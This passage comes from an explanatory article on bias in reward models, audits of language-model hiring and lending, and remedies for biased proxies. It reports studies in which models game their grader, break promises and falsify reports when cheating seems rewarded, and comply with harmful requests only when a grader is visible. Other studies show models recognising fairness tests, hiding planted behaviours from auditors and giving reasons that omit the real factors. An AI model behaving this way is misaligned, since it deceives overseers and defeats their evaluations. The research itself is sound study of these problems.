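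The researchers then looked up words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Words for *agency* concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and words for *communion* concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for something bad. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the top ten answers for both families, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

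To test whether the original language models caused this, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. Over about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two families close together, and both still differed from reward models built on Qwen, a third family. An existing pair of reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

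Preferring freedom to love is a slant rather than an error. But a developer who picks a language model for its performance also picks some of its values, and the raters may never have expressed a view on them. These values can enter the formula for KL-penalised training twice, through the original policy π₀ and through the reward r. The experiments mostly used one-word answers, so they show that the reward models favour different things, but not how much a long conversation would differ.

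### Whose opinions score highest

Elle compared how seven open reward models scored the possible answers to 493 survey questions with how 60 groups of Americans answered them. For each question, it converted each model's scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset of conversations, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the groups matched best were broadly the same across models. The correlation between the models' rankings of the groups averaged 0.67, and 0.91 for income groups. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education particularly well.

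Prompting the reward model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably improve its match with that group. Developers therefore can't count on fixing the mismatch by describing the intended users in the prompt.

A reward model can closely match a group without sharing its opinions. If the model scores "agree" and "disagree" equally, the method turns this into a 50–50 split, which perfectly matches an evenly divided group but poorly matches one that is 90% in favour. Some groups may therefore look well represented because their members disagree with one another. Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of reward models.

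### Stereotypes that cancel in the average

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models with 2,123 sentence pairs. Both sentences in a pair could follow the same short context, but one fitted a stereotype and the other contradicted it. The table shows results for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model that led its size class on a standard benchmark when it was released. The percentages are converted from the paper's log-odds.

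| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks almost neutral because biases in opposite directions cancel out. The result for religion could be due to chance, since it is based on only 78 pairs. The gender and profession results are typical. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured profession stereotypes, while none significantly favoured the opposite. For race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the reverse.

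A second test changed only the pronouns in sentences about people at work. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, but another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the female version higher in 65%. A third, ArmoRM-8B, showed almost no gender preference here, although it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models the researchers studied in detail. Skywork-8B's preference for the male version fell to 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion.

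A reward model can also avoid stereotypes by favouring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped one that fitted the context in 56% of pairs, whereas the other four models scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 87–95%. When the prompt explicitly instructed it to continue the text, InternLM2-7B behaved much like the others.

Higher scores on the standard benchmark correlated with less racial and religious stereotyping (0.56 and 0.52 across 24 models), but not with less gender stereotyping. The correlations for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared each model only with others built on the same family of language models. As with agency and communion, the choice of starting model seems to matter a great deal.

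### From preferences to the people in a video

Tests like these measure the reward model's scores but not their effect on the model trained on them. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias in video generation from human choices between pairs of images, through the reward model, to the video model trained on its scores. In one collection of these choices, HPDv2, raters tended to choose pictures of men over pictures of women for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. In another, Pick-a-Pic, they tended to choose pictures of women for 11 of 18.

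The researchers next measured how three reward models scored pictures of men and women doing the same things. HPSv2.0 was trained on the HPDv2 dataset, PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2.1 on a later dataset that its developers have not released. The researchers then tuned the same video model with each reward model and requested videos of 42 activities, using prompts that gave the person's ethnicity but not their gender. They also built two reward models, one to prefer men and one to prefer women.

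| Reward model used for tuning | Men's lead in reward (standard deviations) | Men's share of people in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

Each reward model's preference predicted the direction of the change but not its size. HPSv2.1 had only a very slight preference for women, yet it reduced the share of men more than the reward model built to prefer women did. One possible reason is that the researchers measured the preferences on still pictures from a different generator, and these pictures may not resemble the video model's frames.

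Mixing reward models makes the result even harder to predict. T2V-Turbo is an existing video model whose developers used HPSv2.1 with two other reward models. Men's share was 92% in T2V-Turbo, up from 88% in the model it was built on.

Tuning did much less about the lack of ethnic diversity. When the prompt specified neither gender nor ethnicity, 374 of the untuned model's 420 videos showed people who appeared to be White. Cai and colleagues report that tuning with HPSv2.1 reduced this imbalance, but their score appears to use a baseline that changes with the number of ethnic groups in the videos. Converted back into counts, the score gives 390 of 420 videos showing people who appeared to be White after tuning, up from 374. The counts come from other AI models, which agreed with human judges less closely on ethnicity than on gender.

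### Equal accuracy, opposite failures

Language models trained against different reward models also learn different biases. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two small reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both scored the preferred answer higher in 79.8% of comparisons not used in training. Two much larger reward models provided an independent measure of quality, like the "gold" model in the 2022 experiments on over-optimisation.

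The researchers borrowed the economic term "rent" for reward that quality does not justify. For example, if training raises the proxy reward by 1 point and quality by 0.4, 60% of the gain is rent. In their experiments, rent made up between 41% and 66% of the gain. Quality levelled off but barely fell, so most of the rent was wasted optimisation rather than over-optimisation in the strict sense.

To see what the language models had learned, the researchers asked them 300 ordinary factual questions and roughly 300 questions about nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things.

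| Language model | Reward model | Correct, ordinary questions | No answer, ordinary questions | Invented details, nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident details, and both language models trained against it invented such details almost every time. The Llama reward model rewarded signs of diligence, such as advice on where to look something up, and the models trained against it often stopped answering. On a test that checked only for invented facts, the last model in the table would have scored far better than the original Llama model, even though it answered almost no ordinary questions correctly.

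Sycophancy barely changed. Neither reward model consistently scored answers higher or lower for following a user's mistaken suggestion, so training did not push the language model towards or away from this habit. In the invented example of the Great Wall, by contrast, the raters favoured agreement, and training made it more common. Training can therefore leave a fault unchanged if the reward model does not penalise it, but makes the fault more common if the reward model gives it higher scores.

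Longer answers were associated with 14–30% of the rent. In the most extreme case, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens (words or parts of words). Formatting such as bold text and bullet points accounted for 35% of the rent when both models came from Qwen, but for very little under the Llama reward model. Heavy formatting also became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training in three series of published open models.

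Reward models also scored answers from language models in their own family slightly too high, by 0.10–0.17 standard deviations, but training did not increase this advantage. The language models in these experiments had fewer than two billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to commercial systems. The contrast between the two reward models is more informative because they were equally accurate and were trained on comparisons from the same pool.

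### When the grader and the user want different things

Training can make a habit more common even if the model never learns what earns the reward. A more capable model may also learn to work out what its *grader* rewards. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, such as a reward model or an automatic test of computer code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

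Several recent models have shown signs of reward-seeking. The AI evaluation group METR found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases. These results cannot be used to rank the developers because they come from different measures and tasks, and newer models have since replaced all three.

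Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one trying to do what the developer intended whenever the grader rewards that behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of artificial news articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.

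Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a specific file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, told that grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, told that grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
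| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply less honest. That belief now made a difference of 78 percentage points, up from 16. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The same thing happened with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents put the grader in conflict with users or OpenAI's leadership, the later versions increasingly followed the grader. Behaviour changed much less over training when the conflict was between users and the leadership, which makes it unlikely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents. However, the increase was small or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests.

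The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it usually identified the right target. But the model trained to please users still seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, so small differences are weak evidence.

The result may not apply to every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that training sometimes, but not always, makes a model favour its grader.

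### Why a general habit might win

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation, using the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution, to study how traits spread during training. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had a second trait. This trait became more common if it tended to occur with high quality and less common if it tended to occur with low quality. It never appeared if no action had it to begin with.

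A small scoring advantage compounds over rounds of training. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and each round raises the odds of flattery by 10% because flattering answers score slightly better. After 20 rounds, 63% of answers will be flattering, and after 40 rounds, 92%.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a developer divides training equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in just 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. Varied training is a common remedy for shortcuts, but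 it may not help against a strategy that works wherever there is a grader.

Faulty graders can also reward cheating directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on some of its worst training tasks, many of which encouraged cheating. This model often cheated on graded tasks. On ordinary requests it behaved no worse than the standard version, and it still refused to help with serious harm. But it could agree to help with the same kinds of harmful request when the prompt mentioned grading and the model could see a grader. Its bad behaviour remained tied to grading, much as the late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader would reward.

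## Why the bias is hard to see

Anthropic's experimental version of Claude complied with harmful requests only when a grader was visible, so a test that hid the grader would have missed the problem. A system that is always biased can also pass its tests, most simply because they use the same faulty measure as its training.

### Checking a proxy against itself

Suppose the hiring company tests its tool on 200 employees, 100 from each group, whose records it kept out of training. Half of each group do good work, but managers give poor ratings to 20 of the 50 good workers in group B.

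| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Do good work | 50 | 50 |
| Have a good rating | 50 | 30 |
| Good rating, tool recommends | 45 of 50 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Poor rating, tool recommends | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Good work, tool recommends | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

The company can't see the first and last rows. Measured against the ratings, the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, so it passes a test for equal error rates. In fact, it overlooks five good workers in group A and 21 in group B.

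A tool that predicted the ratings more accurately would make the result look even better. If it matched them perfectly, it would pass any test that measures errors against the ratings, because it would have none in either group, but it would still miss 20 good workers in group B. The health program's calibration on cost was misleading in the same way.

The company might notice that the tool recommends 50 people from group A and only 34 from group B. But the difference seems justified, because the ratings show fewer good workers in group B. Only a separate measure of the work could expose the problem. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing methods, notes that some standard fairness measures need the true outcome for each person and calls this "a strong assumption".

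### Explanations that never mention the trait

Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't stop a model from discriminating through stand-ins for them. It also removes the records auditors need to measure the discrimination, so some auditors guess each person's race from details such as name and address. Suppose a lender approves 80% of one group and 60% of another of the same size, and the auditor guesses wrongly for one person in five in each group. The approval rates then appear to be 76% and 64%, so a gap of 20 points looks like 12.

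*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) links voter records to insurance data in North Carolina and finds that errors in guessing people's race vary with a neighbourhood's racial mix and economic conditions. An auditor therefore can't correct the estimate of bias just by scaling it up.

Explanations of single decisions can hide the trait too. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define an explanation as a set of an applicant's features that guarantees the same decision for anyone who shares them, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. In their example, from a simplified German credit dataset, a model rates a man called Yahya a good risk. The explanation lists his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the new one (a car) and the fact that he is single.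 It does not mention gender, and changing Yahya's recorded gender would not change the decision. But no woman in the dataset is both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men.

Sonna and Grastien also prove that changing the recorded gender is an unreliable test. Whenever other features can reveal the trait like this, someone could build two systems that treat every real applicant identically, although one passes the test and the other fails. They differ only in how they would treat applicants who do not exist, such as a single woman who wants to buy a car.

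Even so, they judge Yahya's decision fair because the woman they treat as his counterpart, who is in the same categories for age, savings and loan length, also gets a good rating if she is not single. That pairing rests on an assumption about what marital status indicates for men and for women, which a lender would have to defend. An explanation that fits only one group is a reason to check how the other group fares, but it does not prove discrimination.

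### Opposite biases that cancel

A single average can look neutral when a system has strong biases in opposite directions, as the reward model Skywork-8B did with stereotypes. Averages can also hide bias against people who belong to two groups at once. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which language models scored candidates with women's names higher, and those with Black men's names lower, than others with comparable qualifications. If Black women gain as much as Black men lose, an audit by race alone will show no bias.

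Individual decisions can also cancel out. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-5.4-mini advanced the Black applicants 0.14 percentage points more often, a difference of about 34 pairs that could easily be chance. Yet every model released since 2024 made different decisions about the two applicants in at least 547 pairs. For GPT-5.4-mini, this means more than 250 white applicants and more than 250 Black applicants were denied an interview that the otherwise identical applicant got.

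Those flips may not be due to race, since any change of name might change a borderline decision. The study did not report how often swapping one white name for another would do so. The zero average shows that the model has no overall preference, but names may still make a difference to individual applicants.

Auditors can also disagree about which pattern counts as bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026) covers 7,909 decisions by four models and measures both how far apart the groups' scores are and whether the groups differ consistently. The two measures flagged different results. Some scores were far apart but in no consistent order among the groups, while some shifts were consistent but too small to widen the spread. A consistent effect appeared only in hiring, on three of the four models, and still needs replication.

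### Reasons that leave out what mattered

The reasoning a language model writes before it decides can leave out a bias that affects the decision. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models questions containing text that hinted at a particular answer. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Later work found that some models trained specifically to reason wrote that they had not seen a hint, even when they had plainly used it.

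Karvonen and Marks looked for the same problem in simulated hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They changed the names on real IT résumés to signal race and gender, then asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts gave little context, the instruction worked, and racial gaps in interview rates stayed at about 2 percentage points or less.

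The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. This produced gaps of up to 12 points, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking three commercial models to reason step by step removed the bias in the Meta setting, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

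None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender. The most telling test used a scenario in which Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed Black and female candidates 10–11 points more often. The model changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, and it justified its decisions on other grounds in all 63 cases. Each justification looks sound when read alone, and only comparing the two versions reveals the bias. Removing names would not have eliminated the bias, because the models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group at a historically Black college.

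In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this kind of comparison. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, it writes pairs of applications that should differ only in that factor, and the researchers test whether the decisions change. They count an influence as hidden if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

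Seven models that handled job, loan and university applications showed hidden influences of 1.5 to 6 points. All the gender effects favoured women and all the racial ones favoured minorities. In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 saw the same finances twice, with a different sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one response, but concluded in the other that good credit outweighed them. Few auditors would think to test for some of the other influences. For example, two of Google's Gemma models had loan approval rates 3 to 4 points higher when applicants wrote formally.

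Some of these influences may be legitimate, and the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended factor. The method also misses some biases, catching 85% of those the researchers secretly instructed a model to have.

There is some evidence that training models to reason makes their explanations more honest. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tested only hints that invited sycophancy. But when Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary counterpart on loan decisions, they found the same number of hidden biases in both.

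Models differ in how often they mention race. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But whether a model mentions such a detail does not show whether the detail affected its decision. Grok sometimes called the details it mentioned irrelevant.

### What tests of newer models find

The direction of the bias has changed. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 in the study by Gao, Jiang and Yan, favoured white names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and most of the later models also favoured women. The researchers suspect that developers' later training caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

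Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. Black job applicants may have gained about 0.05 points on a five-point rating scale, too little to be sure of. Being first in a list of four raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or gender.

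Their study also shows how an obvious test can fail. When the models saw one application under four names, they gave all four the same rank every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties don't show whether the models were hiding a preference from the examiner or had none, because the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. To get usable rankings, the researchers spread the names across applications of different quality. The models then described the request as a test only 2% of the time, and there was still no reliable gap between the names' rankings.

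These results are compatible with the larger gaps reported in 2025, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with minimal prompts. An audit that finds no bias applies only to the prompt and format tested, and an employer may use others. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés and also found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames that indicate caste. But the models' decisions often disagreed with the reasons they gave, and when they compared two candidates, the order of the résumés affected their choice.

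Bias can also enter before the final decision. *MortarBench* (2026) tests models on mortgage paperwork. It adds a deposit to a bank statement, changes only the sender's name, and asks which deposits could be of foreign origin. Seven models flagged deposits from people with English names in 15.7% of cases. For company names, the rate was on average 64.9 percentage points higher when the name was not English. The question invites a guess, and the name was the only clue. But extra checks on some applicants' money could delay their loans, and an audit of approvals alone would not detect this.

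A model can also make equal decisions while processing applicants unequally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. Approval rates were the same. The researchers then measured the average difference that the names made to the model's internal signals and added it back at certain layers. This reversed nearly all the decisions in some conditions, though the effect was much stronger in one racial direction than in the other.

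The experiment multiplied the signal by between 5 and 40 before adding it, so it shows that the information can affect a decision, but not that it does so in normal use. A more practical worry is that a second language model rewrote the prompt so that Black applicants did worse, without ever asking for discrimination. A lender that changes its prompt after an audit can't assume that the audit's result still holds.

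### Finding a behaviour that somebody planted

Auditors of a real system don't know what there is to find, so they can't tell how much they missed. One solution is to plant a known behaviour in a model and test whether auditors find it. In 2025, Anthropic had teams of researchers look for an objective it had trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. Most of the models were further trained not to disclose their hidden behaviour.

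An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows how its success varied with the access it had beyond ordinary chat.

| Additional access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
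| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote the many different prompts. Without it, the same techniques were no better than chat. Some tools for reading a model's internal signals helped with the easier models, but none matched the best prompt-only tools.

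The agent's findings also depended on the tool it used. With chat alone, it detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but excessive deference in only 17. With the summaries, it detected the animal welfare concern in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. These results suggest that sycophancy is hard to catch by talking to a chatbot, though a stronger investigator would probably do better. Biases that arise by accident may be easier to find than planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to deny them, or harder, because they may be less distinct.

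### The case that algorithms are easier to examine

These difficulties should be weighed against those of examining a person. Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that using algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. People who discriminate may lie about it, and often they don't know their own reasons. An eye-tracking study cited in the paper found that recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a résumé. Nobody can repeat a recruiter's decision with only the applicant's name changed, as they could with an algorithm.

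An investigator can run an algorithm as often as they like, ask what it was trained to predict, from which records and with which inputs, and retrain it with one choice changed. Kleinberg and colleagues show how to use these checks to divide a gap between groups into the parts that come from the chosen outcome, the inputs and the training procedure. Whatever remains reflects differences that existed before anyone built the algorithm. They don't think anybody needs to understand the finished algorithm line by line, because the choices that matter are the ones people made when building it.

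The studies of language models support half of this argument. No human recruiter could have judged the 24,024 pairs of applications without noticing, and the unfaithful explanations matter less if an investigator can change the name and see whether the decision changes. The other half is harder to apply because a language model was not trained to predict a single recorded outcome for job applicants, and outsiders usually can't see the comparisons used to train its reward model.

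Kleinberg and colleagues warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now unless rules require builders to store the training data, the objective and the other components, and to let investigators examine and experiment with them. The hiring example shows that investigators also need a record of outcomes that does not depend on the proxy. Obermeyer's team had such a record for the health program, along with the program's inputs and objective, but outside auditors rarely get that much access.

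New York City's audit law falls well short of these conditions. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits comparing how often people of each sex and race are selected or score above the median. The audits don't have to disclose the tool's objective or how well the chosen people did their jobs. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search lasting more than a year found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

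The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. American regulators use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. An earlier study of 13 audit reports found that 96% of the reported ratios were above that level. But Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could fall below it once the audits account for applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If it also advances 5 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex, and all 50 are women, then it has advanced 50 of 150 women and the true ratio is 0.67.

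Measuring at the median is another weakness, because few employers interview half of their applicants, and stricter selection can widen the gap between groups, as in the earlier table of thresholds. A tool that selects the lower-scoring group at 0.82 times the other group's rate at the median passes, but that ratio could fall to 0.55 when an employer interviews only the top 3% of the higher-scoring group.

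Employers may also choose what to publish. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found audits for 14. The researchers reasoned that companies were more likely to post good results, because a lawyer might see publishing evidence of discrimination as riskier than ignoring the law. Enforcement has been weak enough to make ignoring the law a reasonable risk. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective".

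Lawsuits may reveal more than the audits have. Gao, Jiang and Yan report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted builders to keep their data and records so that a court could order a company to hand them over in a case like this.

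## Remedies, and bias that moves when it is corrected

If a court obtains a hiring tool's data and objective and finds the tool is biased, somebody still has to decide what to change. The company could replace the managers' ratings with a better measure of good work, or withhold the details that let the model reproduce the managers' bias. A social media platform could rank posts by something other than engagement, and a chatbot's developer could train less hard against the reward model. All of these changes can help, but they can also create a new bias in something nobody is measuring.

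### Better labels and combined outcomes

The most direct repair is to predict something closer to the target, as the health-cost program did with its new label. That was possible because medical records already showed how ill the patients were, but the hiring company has no independent record of how well its employees work.

A company could average several flawed measures instead of relying on one. Suppose managers rate women half a point too low, while the company's records of output and of errors are fair to both sexes. If all three measures use the same scale, their average understates women's work by only 0.17 points. But averaging only reduces errors that the measures don't share. If managers also give the best clients to men, the output records will understate women's work too.

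### Letting experts choose the inputs

Without a better label, a developer can still limit what a model learns from a bad one. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions staff had scored each applicant from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then corrupted them by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They trained models on the corrupted scores and judged the models' choices by the original scores.

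A common approach is to turn each application into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The embeddings revealed applicants' gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. By the researchers' formula, rewriting a woman's application to look like a man's raises its predicted score by about

1.82b − 0.67

points. With b = 1, that is 1.15 points for the same qualifications. With b = 2.5, almost no women were left among the top 20% of applicants.

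The researchers then replaced the embeddings with a rubric of 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant. Most concerned grades and courses, and the rest covered essays, work history and letters of recommendation. Language models filled in the rubric for each applicant, and the final model received only those measures. Changing the signals of gender now made almost no difference to the predicted score. At every level of bias, the rubric model selected the strongest group of students and the most even mix of men and women.

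Two alternatives did worse. Removing names, pronouns and similar signals before computing the embeddings still left enough information to predict gender with an AUC of 0.81. Averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each application passes any test that swaps those signals, but it produced a group with fewer women and weaker academic records. This happened because, as the −0.67 in the formula shows, the embedding model slightly favoured applications that looked like women's even with uncorrupted scores, apparently because gender stood in for relevant information that the embeddings had missed. Averaging removed that advantage without restoring the information, so it penalised qualified women.

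Giving a model both the embeddings and the rubric improved its predictions of the corrupted scores but worsened its predictions of the original ones, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result on extra inputs would suggest. The rubric offers a practical way to decide which inputs to leave out.

However, the test favoured the rubric. The original scores came from the admissions process whose staff had helped to write the rubric, so the "correct" answer depended almost entirely on things the rubric measured. The artificial bias also depended only on gender. If referees wrote weaker letters for equally good women, the rubric would record the weaker letters. The model also still learns from the biased scores how much each measure should count. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If more women than men do it, scores biased against women can lead the model to undervalue it.

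### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can change its ranking without a perfect measure of a post's value to a user. Milli and colleagues used the answers from their Twitter audit to simulate a feed based on stated preferences. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the engagement-based feed, and its tweets made readers feel happier.

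However, hostility declined mainly because the feed dropped tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before, and tweets from the other side became rarer. The feed may have reinforced what readers already believed, though it did not significantly change how they felt about either side.

A small change to how ties were broken avoided much of this problem. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had chosen among them at random. When they favoured tweets without hostility instead, the feed contained far less hostile content and did not become more one-sided. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per user, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to show. A real platform has thousands of candidate tweets but rarely has survey answers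 about them.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users set the weights in the ranking formula. It uses the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' study of X. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's score is the sum of the ratings multiplied by their weights. If a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.25 and wealth to −0.5, a post rated 4, 4 and 2 on those values scores 4 + 1 − 1 = 4.

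The researchers tested whether people could tell that the weights had worked. They showed 141 X users two versions of their own feed, one ordered by a value the user held strongly and the other by X. Users picked the right one 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several. Recognition dropped with the second weight, and changing more made little further difference.

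When people could set all 19 weights, the order of posts in their feeds had almost no relation to X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06). The experiments measured recognition, not satisfaction or well-being, so they don't show whether anyone was better off. As a side effect, the new ranking made all four broad groups of values more prominent on average, including the group that covers achievement, power and wealth. A post that expresses no values always scores zero, so the formula tends to push jokes and small talk below posts with a message.

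### Limits on optimisation

A developer who can't find a better reward can try to limit the damage from the one they have. The usual methods are a KL penalty, early stopping, combining several reward models, and retraining the reward model as the language model changes.

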